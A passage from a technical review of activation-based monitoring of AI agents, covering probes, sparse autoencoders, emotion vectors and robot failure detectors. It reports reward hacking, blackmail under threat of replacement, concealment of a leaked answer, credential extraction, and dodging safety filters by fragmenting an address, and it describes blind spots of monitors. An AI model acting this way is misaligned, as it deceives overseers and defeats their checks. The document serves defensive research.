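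Nobody has compared this level score with an activation difference on the same agent runs, so it's unclear whether the subtraction in *Get my drift?* would help or hurt here.

The probe also learned to recognise what the agent had just read rather than what it was trying to do, because a turn counted as positive only if the most recent tool result contained an attack. If an agent read a planted instruction at step 10 and was still obeying it at step 12, after reading a clean file, step 12 counted as negative. Dong and colleagues describe a gap between knowledge and action. The probe's AUROC was 0.999 even on attacks they had rewritten until Qwen3-8B obeyed them.

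Even the claim that such a probe recognises attacks needs checking. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) tests a probe on an agent that operates a computer by looking at its screen. The probe separated steps with planted instructions from clean steps with an AUROC of 0.998. Its AUROC was only 0.489 when separating real instructions from scrambled controls, which is no better than chance, and the controls scored higher on average. The probe had apparently learned to detect unusual text, whether or not it made sense as an instruction. The test had only 20 steps with real instructions, but the same problem could affect much larger studies. Testing on new attacks, as Dong and colleagues did, doesn't rule it out, because new attacks are unusual text too.

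### Movement over a whole run

Mammen and colleagues studied how a model's activations change as an agent works without an attacker. They had three small coding models solve tasks in a Linux command line (200 tasks), a database (1,014) and a Python interpreter (971). Each run lasted at most ten turns. Afterwards, they fed the recorded text back through the same model to recover its activations and tried to predict from them whether the run had succeeded.

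The first method, Latent Trajectory Dynamics (LTD), reduces a run to 28 numbers that describe movement. These include the average and extremes of the cosine similarity between neighbouring steps, the path efficiency, and the speed of the transitions from reasoning to action and from action to feedback. The second, the Action Representation Probe (ARP), averages the final-layer activations from the end of each action over the whole run, which discards information about movement. It then compresses the average to 64 numbers and fits a logistic regression. The baseline is an earlier method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which needs no activations. It uses 48 features to summarise the probabilities the model assigned to its own words over the run.

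| Model | Environment | HTC (output probabilities) | LTD (movement) | ARP (action probe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | Command line | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| Qwen 14B | Database | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| Qwen 14B | Python | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Qwen 7B | Command line | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| Qwen 7B | Database | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
| Qwen 7B | Python | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
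| DeepSeek 6.7B | Command line | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | Database | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | Python | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

The action probe has a higher AUROC than the movement features in eight of the nine settings. The exception is DeepSeek on the command line, where the model solved fewer than 50 of 200 tasks, so chance may have played a part. The movement features beat the output probabilities in only five settings, and both average 0.697 across all nine, compared with 0.761 for the probe.

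This result isn't quite conclusive evidence against using movement between steps, because most of LTD's features record how far an activation moved but not in which direction, while ARP keeps 64 numbers describing where the activations were. A probe that used the full difference between neighbouring steps, as *Get my drift?* does with two readings, would be a fairer comparison with ARP, but Mammen and colleagues don't report one.

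The larger problem is that the probes predict task success, not whether the agent is working honestly towards the user's goal. An accurate probe trained to predict passing tests would classify the coding run with copied answers as a success. The study does not show how activations change when an agent changes its goal or begins to deceive.

The features also summarise finished runs. An average over all actions, or the smallest similarity between any two steps, can be computed only at the end, so the results don't measure detection delay. Mammen and colleagues point out that their probe takes less than 0.05 milliseconds and could run before each action, but the AUROCs in the table are for whole-run averages, and scores from single actions would probably be noisier.

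### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Two methods from 2026 do score individual steps. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, come closer than anyone else to measuring abnormal change between steps. From 100 successful runs, their model learns how activations normally move from one step to the next. Given a failed run, it predicts an activation $\hat{h}_t$ for each step and scores the step by its squared distance from that prediction:

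$$e_t = \|h_t - \hat{h}_t\|^2.$$

This addresses the main objection to plain displacement. An agent's activations may change a lot when it stops reading and starts editing, but if the same happens in successful agents, the prediction should change too and the score should stay low. Yeh and colleagues report that their method identified faulty steps with higher F1 scores (a measure that accounts for both missed steps and wrongly flagged ones) than prompting large language models to find them, by 20% on familiar kinds of task and 7% on unfamiliar ones.

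As built, though, it works only on finished runs. The model places each step at the fraction $t/T$ of the run, which requires knowing the run's total length, and it draws a smooth curve through all the activations, including later ones. A live monitor would need a version that uses only the steps so far.

Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, learn from failed runs instead. Their method, SOAP, needs to know that a run failed but not where. It collects the activations of all the steps and finds the directions along which they vary, in order of importance. The leading directions mostly reflect shared features such as formatting, and the last ones are mostly noise, so the method keeps a band $C$ of directions. If $v_t$ is the activation of step $t$ and $u_c$ is one of these directions, the base score is

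$$S_t = \frac{1}{q_t + \epsilon}, \qquad q_t = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} (v_t \cdot u_c)^2.$$

This score is a level score. Ordinary steps make up most of the collection, so they tend to have large components in the band and low scores, while a step that fits the usual pattern poorly gets a high score.

Used alone, it tends to point too late. In one of their examples, an agent clicks on the wrong link at step 12 and then spends the rest of the run trying to recover from an irrelevant page. The failed recoveries can look worse than the click. SOAP corrects for this by passing part of each later step's score back to the steps it drew on, using the model's attention weights (which govern how much each token takes from earlier ones) as a guide. If $w_{i,t}$ is the share of step $t$'s attention to earlier steps that goes to step $i$, the corrected score is

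$$\tilde{S}_i = S_i + \gamma\,\frac{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t} S_t}{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}}.$$

Suppose a trajectory has three steps with base scores 2, 1 and 3, and the first contains the mistake. Step 2 can attend only to step 1, while step 3 gives 80% of its attention to step 1 and 20% to step 2. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the first step's score rises to $2 + 0.6 \times (1 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 3)/1.8 = 3.13$, the second's rises to $1 + 0.6 \times 3 = 2.8$, and the third's stays at 3. The step with the mistake now ranks first. Step 2 gains the full $0.6 \times 3$ from step 3 even though it receives only 20% of step 3's attention, because the formula averages over later steps and step 2 has only one.

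Using activations from Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP identified the decisive step in 47.6% of failed runs in a collection with at most ten turns per run, compared with 39.2% without the correction and 16.7% for the method of Yeh and colleagues. In a collection averaging 52 turns per run, SOAP reached 34.5%, compared with 10.1%. Yeh and colleagues designed their method to find every step that contributed to a failure, not just the decisive one, so this comparison puts it at a disadvantage.

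The claim that SOAP needs no step labels is true only of its training. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used a separate set of labelled runs to choose the layer, the band of directions and $\gamma$, and accuracy depends heavily on these choices. On the shorter runs, before the correction, the leading directions gave an accuracy of 12.7% and the last ones 6.3%. Every run in these tests had failed, so the tests don't measure a false-alarm rate.

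Displacement measures could also point too late, as SOAP's scores do, because the largest jump in a run may come when the agent meets the consequences of a mistake rather than when it makes the mistake. Some failures may involve no jump. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task by how closely they followed the usual route to a solution. The two groups were indistinguishable a quarter and halfway through, and the gap became statistically significant only after 75% of the run. The paper studied actions rather than activations, and ordinary failure rather than deception. But if activations also diverge gradually, comparing each step with the previous one would reveal little, and comparing it with the start of the task or with successful runs would be more likely to detect the change.

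### Whether activations add anything to the transcript

A sceptic could object that all this machinery is unnecessary, because a language model computes its activations from text. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the argument a precise form. Let $O$ be everything a monitor could observe up to some point, $Y$ the event it wants to predict, and $A$ the activation. If the model's weights are fixed and $O$ includes all the text the model has processed, then $A = f(O)$ for some fixed function $f$, and

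$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0.$$

The left-hand side is the information the activation adds about the event once the text is known. It is zero because anyone with the text could, in principle, run the model and compute the activation, as Mammen and colleagues did when they recovered activations from recorded runs. Any alarm rule $r(A)$ is therefore also a rule on the text, $r(f(O))$. The same holds for displacement and path efficiency, which are calculated from activations.

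The proposition applies to ideal monitors with unlimited data and computing power. A real text monitor may never learn $f$, while a probe receives $f$'s output directly, in a form from which a simple formula can compute the answer. If the text monitor can't see part of the text, such as a private system prompt or hidden reasoning, $O$ is incomplete and the activation may also carry information that the monitor lacks.

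Reading an activation also takes very little compute. Gao found that saving one layer's activations from a 7-billion-parameter agent added no measurable delay to a single request, and a 0.067% delay when the model handled eight at once. In most of Gao's tests, the text monitor used for comparison relied on forecasts from a second model with 14 billion parameters.

Gao's experiments give mixed evidence on whether adding activations to a text monitor helps in practice. Adding them raised the AUROC from 0.940 to 0.957 for recognising high-stakes requests, where the text monitor used only word patterns, and from 0.899 to 0.935 for predicting whether a model would refuse a request. Neither task involves an agent working through steps. On AgentDojo, where the monitor predicted whether the agent would obey a planted instruction, adding activations raised the AUROC from 0.786 to 0.799 but had lowered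 it from 0.902 to 0.888 in earlier checks on the development data. For browser agents, the AUROC rose from 0.850 to 0.871, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Gao's separate results on alarms at fixed thresholds are less favourable.

A monitor that uses activations may not need the agent's own. Dong and colleagues had Qwen3-8B read transcripts from other agents, and a probe on its activations detected planted instructions about as well as probes on the agents' own activations. SOAP also accepts activations from a separate model. This is useful when an agent's weights are private, but, as with attributions from a stand-in model, the separate model's activations may not reflect a change of purpose that the agent kept out of its text.

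Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, measured what a monitor loses without the original run's activations. In their main task, a model judged whether the writer of an online anecdote was in the wrong, after a user had hinted at an answer. Monitors attached to the same model had to predict whether its answer would have been different without the hint. One monitor used activations from the original run. Others used activations produced when the model read an altered version of the exchange: a paraphrase, the same words in a single message, or the original conversation with an extra system prompt.

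Across four models, monitors with the original states had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. Those with the same words in a different format, or with the extra prompt, reached 0.95 to 0.97, and those with a paraphrase reached 0.87 to 0.91. Monitors with the original states also did better on a second task, in which a model reviewed a code change containing a planted instruction. Across both tasks, their overall advantage over the best altered version was at most 0.014, but it was often larger in cases where rewording the anecdote changed whether the hint had made a difference. In those cases, the model's behaviour depends on details that a second reading of similar text might not reproduce.

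All of these monitors used activations, so the experiment measures how much the original computations help, not how much activations improve on text. Oldfield and colleagues confirmed that their monitors can detect information that is absent from the transcript. They added a random vector to the activations, with either a positive or a negative sign, and the monitors learned to identify the sign. An inability to use such information therefore doesn't explain the small advantage in the main experiment. The simplicity of the tasks may explain it, since the models answered with a single token and with their reasoning switched off. Internal state could matter far more in an agent that reasons and acts over 40 steps, but no one has run the comparison on such an agent.

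## Changes in interpretable features and in descriptions of activations

Displacement shows that an activation changed but not what changed in it. A monitor with accurate descriptions of what is active at each step could ignore a change from reading code to editing it and report a change from debugging to cheating.

### A short list of features for every step

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into one strength per feature,

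$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + b),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the feature directions $u_i$:

$$\hat{h} = c + \sum_i a_i u_i.$$

Training adjusts all these quantities to minimise

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i.$$

The squared distance penalises a poor reconstruction, and the sum penalises the use of many features, so a larger $\lambda$ produces shorter lists. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* applies an autoencoder with 16,384 features to OpenVLA, a robot controller built on a language model. OpenVLA's activations have 4,096 entries, and about fifty features are active at any one token. On one set of tasks, the lists of active features left 22.3% of the variation in the activations unexplained when the robot started from new positions. A monitor that reads only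 the lists can't detect changes in that remainder.

A step of a language-model agent may contain hundreds of tokens, each with its own list of features. The simplest way to merge these lists is to keep each feature's highest strength during the step. The table shows invented results for two pairs of neighbouring steps in the coding run. The agent stops reading and starts editing between steps 10 and 11, and it starts copying answers between steps 24 and 25.

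| Feature | Step 10 | Step 11 | Step 24 | Step 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Python code | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reading files | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error messages | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Editing files | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Running tests | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected outputs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Shortcuts | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Overlap is the number of features active at both steps divided by the number active at either. Steps 10 and 11 share two features out of six, an overlap of 0.33. Steps 24 and 25 have the same four features, so their overlap is 1, and a monitor that uses overlap would raise an alarm at the harmless change and miss the copying. A weighted distance takes the strengths into account:

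$$D = \frac{\sum_i |a_i - a'_i|}{\sum_i \max(a_i, a'_i)}.$$

This gives $4/15 = 0.27$ for the move to editing and $13/21 = 0.62$ for the start of copying. The weighted distance has the opposite weakness, because it barely changes when an important new feature activates weakly. It also needs a common scale. If one feature normally peaks at 50 and another at 2, the first will dominate the distance unless the monitor divides each feature's activation by its usual maximum.

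Both measures treat all features as equally relevant. A watch list includes only features that someone has judged worrying, such as "expected outputs" and "shortcuts" in the table. The monitor can raise an alarm when either feature exceeds 3 (a level score) or when either rises by at least 3 in one step (a shift score). In this example, both rules raise an alarm at step 25 and neither does at step 11.

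A watch list works only if someone thought of the right concept and the autoencoder has learned a feature for it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, studied a model that researchers had trained to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. An autoencoder trained on general text had features for some of the habits the model learned, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the motive behind them. Retraining the autoencoder can also change the list. In the robot study, two autoencoders trained from different random starts shared 81% to 83% of their named features.

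### Emotion and persona vectors

Instead of training an autoencoder and then naming its features, researchers can choose a concept and build a direction for it. Anthropic did this for 171 emotion words in its study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion. The emotion vector is the average activation over those stories minus the average over all emotions:

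$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \bar{h}.$$

The researchers then removed the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral text. They measure an emotion at a token by projecting the activation onto that emotion's vector. Persona vectors come from a similar contrast, between samples in which the model is prompted to act with different personalities, such as "cautious" or "perfectionist". Both kinds of vector give one number per concept at every token, so a monitor can subtract one step's numbers from the next step's without matching up lists.

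The "desperate" signal is one of these vectors. It rose with each failed attempt at a coding task, which was to add up a list of numbers faster than any honest program could. The model noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that works only for such lists. The signal fell after this shortcut passed the tests, so a reading taken then would look normal even though the program still contained the cheat.

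Anthropic found more generally that emotion vectors reflect the emotion in the current or upcoming passage rather than a lasting state. When Claude writes a story, they temporarily follow the characters' emotions. In a test scenario, a version of the model acting as a company's email assistant learned that another system would soon replace it. The "desperate" vector was active when the model read an executive's pleading emails, and again when it reasoned about its own situation and decided to blackmail him. The vector's activation returned to normal once the model resumed sending ordinary emails. A monitor that flags every sudden rise would flag the reading of the emails as well as the decision to blackmail.

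Token position affects these comparisons, as it does comparisons of raw activations. Anthropic compared signals at the end of a user's message with those at the token immediately before the reply, using prompts in which the user's emotion differed from the one a suitable reply would have. The signals at the two positions had a correlation of only 0.11. The signal just before the reply predicted the reply's emotional content better than the signal at the end of the user's message did, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.59. A shift score should therefore compare the position before one reply with the position before the next, because a comparison across the boundary between speakers mostly measures the change of speaker.

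Anthropic proposes tracking spikes in desperation or panic as an early warning, because one emotion may accompany many kinds of misbehaviour that no one listed in advance. This is a reasonable use of a short-lived signal, but the monitor has to keep its own record of past spikes.

### Descriptions in ordinary language

A natural language autoencoder replaces the list of features with a paragraph of text. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description $z$ of it. The reconstructor, which sees only the description, tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction $\hat{h}(z)$ close to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

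$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A value of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The models first learn from text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brings the figure to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the remaining squared error is 30% of what guessing the average would give.

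A description can produce a good reconstruction and still contain false claims. The verbaliser often invents details, and the rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstruction improved. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, it named a particular chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. These checks all covered claims about the input text, and claims about the model's motives are harder to check because there is no text to compare them with.

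Invented details are a particular problem for a shift score. The verbaliser samples its words at random, so its descriptions of the same activation can differ, and a monitor that compares wording would register a change where there was none. Describing one activation several times would show how much variation to expect. A more robust monitor might count the tokens in each step whose descriptions mention some theme, such as concealment, and compare the counts between steps. None of the work described here on these autoencoders tests such a score.

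Some signals appear at only one token. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. References to deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. An independent analysis of the model's features indicated that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool.

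A monitor that describes only a sample of tokens can miss signals this short. If a signal lasts for 10 tokens of a 3,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens has only about a 15% chance of including any of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues met a similar problem when they looked for signs that the model knew it was being tested. In a blackmail scenario, descriptions of 50 random tokens revealed this awareness less often than the model's own text did, because the text mentioned it only in a small part of a long response.

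Behaviour can also change suddenly without a sudden change in the internal signal. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In the five transcripts that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. Comparing neighbouring steps at the moment of the switch might show little change, but comparing the transcript with ordinary English conversations could have raised an alarm much earlier.

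### Screening Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes feature monitoring on a large scale. The company trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. It then selected features for a list of concepts that included reward hacking, deception and distress, and periodically sampled transcripts from the later stages of training. For feature $i$, the pipeline flagged a transcript if

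$$\max_t a_{i,t} \geq q_i,$$

where $a_{i,t}$ is the feature's strength at token $t$ and $q_i$ is the 99th percentile of the same maximum in a calibration set.

This is a level score. Reordering the recorded strengths would not change the result, so the rule can't distinguish a sudden rise from a feature that is strong throughout. It also gives longer transcripts more chances to reach the threshold. Even if new transcripts resemble the calibration set, about 1% will exceed the threshold for each feature. If 20 features behaved independently, about 18% of transcripts would exceed at least one threshold.

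Later stages of the pipeline filtered out some of these false alarms. A Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts into clusters, and the pipeline discarded clusters where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model in the transcript reading about deception or writing a story with a deceptive character. People reviewed the most concerning clusters that remained.

In one transcript that this process flagged, the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored while a "strategic manipulation" feature was active. In another, the model was supposed to work in a web browser but found a way to run system commands, while features for stealthy investigation and security bypass were active. In a third, less concerning case, the model had to delete some files but had no tool for doing so because of a bug in the training task. It emptied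 the files instead, which was a valid solution, while a feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing was active. Anthropic still considered this transcript worth attention because training on it could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as moral ones. The company presents these cases as examples and gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate for the pipeline.

### The leaked answer

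Anthropic separately analysed an episode from an internal coding session that comes closer to the kind of sudden shift this approach is meant to detect. The model had instructions not to read certain database records, because they contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it wrote a search query that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted that number without disclosing the leak, and widened the confidence interval so that the result would not look suspiciously precise.

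No worrying feature was active while the model wrote the query, which suggests that the leak was an accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for possessing privileged information became strongly active, along with a "point of no return" feature. Features for rationalising theft were active when the model reasoned that it had not meant to see the answer, and features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active as it chose the confidence interval. Descriptions from an activation verbaliser broadly matched these features.

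A monitor comparing the query step with the next one would have detected a clear change before the model submitted anything. But the change might not indicate concealment, because an honest agent that reported the leak would have seen the same forbidden number, and its features for privileged information might have become active too. The features for avoiding suspicion are better evidence of concealment, but they became active later. Anthropic doesn't report a matching honest run, and the episode is one of two cover-ups that it examined, both from early versions of the model. The model also wrote in its reasoning that the interval should be "tight but not implausibly tight", so a monitor reading only that text could have caught the concealment.

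Other episodes developed more gradually. A user asked an early version of Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the signing credentials. It searched the system for them and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. A feature for security risks and data leaks became active when the model first inspected the running processes, and grew stronger as it scanned the memory. A feature for unsafe code was active intermittently and peaked when the model suggested low-level tools for reading memory. Step-to-step comparison might show several moderate rises here but no obvious point at which to stop the agent.

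In another session, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script. The model then left a place for the user to add the setting later. Features for evasion and secrecy were active as it wrote this workaround, although its text mentioned neither. Descriptions of its activations, however, presented the workaround as a legitimate way to meet the request. Anthropic interprets the features as a sign that the model was circumventing a check, not that it believed doing so was wrong. A feature-based alarm for deception would need to distinguish the two.

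### When stronger signals mean less risk

Anthropic compared the turns just before a model took a destructive action, such as deleting files without permission or overwriting a colleague's work, with the turns just before it stopped to think in otherwise similar transcripts. On average, readings before destructive actions were higher on positive emotion vectors and lower on negative emotion vectors and on persona vectors associated with rigour. This differs from the seemingly natural assumption that worrying features rise before harmful actions and reassuring ones fall.

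Experiments that altered the activations, a technique called steering, supported the same conclusion. Strengthening "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Strengthening frustration, paranoia, or rigour-related traits such as "cautious" and "analytical" made it deliberate more and destroy less. A monitor for this behaviour would therefore have to detect a drop in caution. However, the comparison is between groups of transcripts, so it doesn't show how much warning a step-to-step change would give in a single run.

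In Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, Anthropic found that strengthening "calm" reduced cheating on impossible coding tasks and strengthening "desperate" increased it. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models and looked at different misbehaviour. But they make it unlikely that one list of dangerous emotions would work for every model and every kind of harm. A rise in calm could indicate a lower risk of reward hacking but a higher risk of destructive actions.

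The relationship can reverse within a single feature. Strongly amplifying the feature for "unsafe and risky code" suppressed the credential search, often because the model refused to continue on the grounds that the task was unsafe. Weakening the feature also suppressed the search, but there the idea of looking in the system's processes never came up, and the model tried ordinary methods instead. In some other settings, moderate amplification made misbehaviour more common, while strong amplification led to refusals.

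Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the forbidden action and its wrongness. On this account, the feature draws attention to the idea of the action at low strength, but at high strength the negative association dominates and triggers a refusal. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the unsafe-code feature are all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", though the similarity is weak, with a cosine of 0.13. If this explanation is right, the strongest readings may include many runs in which the model is about to refuse. A threshold on the feature's strength, or on the size of its rise, could then flag refusals and miss milder readings that precede the forbidden action.

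A robot controller provides a simpler example of the same problem. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, one feature of the controller $\pi_{0.5}$ was reliably active when the arm was about to move in a particular direction. Forcing it to stay strongly active reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. The feature's name was good enough for predicting the arm's movement, but strengthening the feature had the opposite of the effect the name suggested. The same test on OpenVLA mostly had the expected effect. For 12 of 14 movements, forcing the feature on made at least 92% of steps match its name.

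### Changes in practice with later models

Two months after Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 described much broader monitoring. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic trained probes for concerns such as dishonesty and reward hacking, and for most of the later stages of training ran them on every transcript rather than periodic samples. The probes still measured levels rather than changes. A Claude-based pipeline sorted the highest-scoring transcripts, and another Claude model then investigated the concerning ones, mainly with a natural language autoencoder.

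This investigator looked for places where descriptions of the activations disagreed with the model's stated reasoning at the same point in the run. In one case, the system prompt forbade direct access to the internet, and a filter blocked the model's first attempt to fetch a web page. The model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable. It then split the address into fragments that the filter would not recognise. The descriptions of the activations at those fragments referred to a trick for getting past the filter. Such a mismatch can reveal concealment even if the agent intended it from the start, in which case there may be no change between steps to detect.

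The investigation also showed that what a probe finds can be only loosely related to its name. A probe for boredom, for example, led to a case of reward hacking in which a coding agent found the finished solution to its task in the project's version history, used it, and presented the result without mentioning the source. In another run, the model abandoned an exhaustive search after a single tool call. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it was concerned about running out of tokens, although a counter showed 2.43 million remaining. Anthropic warns that these descriptions can be invented and that, on their own, they show only an association with a concept, not that the model reasoned about it or acted on it.

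Sparse autoencoders were less useful for studying one of the main concerns about the new model, its awareness that its work would be graded during training. Anthropic tried and failed to measure this awareness with sparse autoencoder features, either because the features did not exist or because its procedure for interpreting them was inadequate. Natural language autoencoders found the awareness, and probe results partly matched their findings. A watch list built only from sparse autoencoder features would have had no feature for tracking it. White-box analysis of the later Claude Mythos 5.1 found problems similar to those in other recent models, including knowing fabrication.

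### Robot monitors that read features at every step

The most complete test of a live feature monitor comes from robotics. MIND, the system that *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* introduces, keeps five numbers for each named feature at every step. One records whether the feature is active now. Three are running averages of this record over 4, 16 and 64 steps. The last is a switching rate, the average number of times per step that the feature turned on or off over a recent window:

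$$r_{t,i} = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{s=t-15}^{t} |b_{s,i} - b_{s-1,i}|,$$

where $b_{s,i}$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active at step $s$ and 0 otherwise. A feature that turns on once and stays on within the window contributes $1/16$, while one that alternates at every step gives 1. The rate is high when, for example, a robot hovers over a table and its decision to move down keeps switching on and off.

MIND combines these numbers into a failure score, using logistic regression in most tests. It raises an alarm when the score stays above a threshold for three consecutive steps, and it sets the threshold so that about 5% of successful training runs trigger an alarm. Because most versions of the score are weighted sums, the monitor can report which named features contributed most to an alarm. The comparison system applies the same method to the full activations. The false alarm rate is the share of successful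 runs with at least one alarm.

| Controller and tasks | AUROC, named features | AUROC, full activations | False alarms, named features | False alarms, full activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3% | 2% |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.89 | 0.91 | 5% | 7% |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 | 5% | 7% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, simulated | 0.991 | 0.988 | 3% | 6% |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 | 0.60 | 4% | 4% |
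| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 | 0.63 | 2% | 3% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, real robot, stove | 0.70 | 0.74 | 13% | 13% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, real robot, cups | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% | 13% |

On the simulated $\pi_{0.5}$ tasks, the named features detected 99% of failures, at a median of 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 95% at a median of 25 steps for the full activations. The LingBot-VLA scores cover only the first few frames of each run, and most of the pot failures happened later. The results on the real robot are much weaker, and their confidence intervals include chance. There were only eight successful runs per task, so a single false alarm gives a false alarm rate of 13%. The operator also stopped the robot about two seconds after a failure began, which left little of the failure to detect.

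Removing the running averages and the switching rate lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.81 on the Object tasks and from 0.92 to 0.79 on the Goal tasks, so a feature's recent history is useful. But because the test removed both measures together, the gain could come from how long a feature had been active rather than how often it switched. On the simulated $\pi_{0.5}$ tasks, features from one part of the controller reached an AUROC of 0.976 without either measure.

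The names were less useful for explaining failures than for detecting them. A language model that read the feature record identified the type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, about as often as a simple rule using the same record. Someone who receives such an alarm would have good reason to believe that the robot is failing, but not to trust the stated cause.

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, also studied OpenVLA, on longer tasks, and asked whether the warning comes early enough to be useful. They restored saved simulator states and let the robot try again from each one to estimate the point of no return, after which it almost never succeeded. Their predictor averages feature strengths over the last 40 steps. Its AUROC across all steps was 0.81, compared with 0.80 for the raw activations. Before the point of no return, its AUROC was only 0.71.

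Raising the alarm threshold reduced false alarms but also made timely alarms less frequent and shortened the warning they gave. At a predicted failure probability of 0.5, the monitor raised an alarm before the point of no return in 88% of failures, with a median lead of 190 steps, but it also raised an alarm in 64% of successful runs. At 0.9, it raised false alarms in 14% of successful runs and timely alarms in 33% of failures, with a median lead of 70 steps.

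Rogers and colleagues also examined sudden spikes in the predicted probability of failure, which resemble large shift scores, and found them mostly uninformative. Of these spikes, 83% came after the robot's chance of recovery had already fallen to 10% or less. During the earlier spikes, that chance fell no more than it did in similar periods without a spike. A gradual rise in the predicted probability was more informative. They picked out the spikes partly by eye and used only four new attempts for each estimate of recovery, so the test could have missed small effects.

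To find when an individual feature became important, the same researchers used a measure that ignores brief spikes. It takes the median of the feature's smoothed strength over the next 15 steps and subtracts the median over the previous 15:

$$c_t = \mathrm{median}(a_{t:t+15}) - \mathrm{median}(a_{t-15:t}).$$

With three-step windows instead of 15-step ones and no smoothing, a feature with values 0, 0, 0, 9, 0, 0 scores 0 at the spike, while one with values 0, 0, 0, 4, 5, 4 scores 4 at the rise. In failed attempts to put two coffee pots on a stove, the method repeatedly picked out the moment when the gripper reached a pot and then failed to move it. To ignore brief spikes, the measure needs the next 15 steps before it can score the current one, so a live monitor would run 15 steps behind, and a coding agent could finish copying the answers in less time than that.

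## Consistency of the agent's stated reasoning

A monitor can compare the reasoning an agent states at one step with what it wrote earlier, the action it then takes, and the task the user set. A list of features can't support these comparisons.

### One edit, three explanations

Suppose the user asked the coding agent to fix a leap-year bug in a calendar program. At step 24 the agent writes, "February has the wrong length in 1900. I'll check what the tests expect." At step 25 it copies the expected answers into the program. The table gives three invented lines of reasoning that could accompany this edit.

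| Reasoning at step 25 | Agrees with earlier reasoning | Agrees with the action | Serves the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Forget the leap-year rule. I'll return the values from the answer file." | No | Yes | No |
| "I'll correct the leap-year rule." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "My goal is still to make the tests pass, and these values will do it." | Yes, if the agent has described its goal this way since step 1 | Yes | No |

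An agent that writes the second line can be detected only by its action, and one that writes the third only by the difference between its goal and the user's. A monitor that compares each step with the previous one would catch only the agent that writes the second line. It would also flag an honest agent that wrote, "The leap-year rule is fine after all. The error comes from the time zone." That statement contradicts step 24, but a good programmer would write it after reading a new error message.

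### Turning two passages into a score

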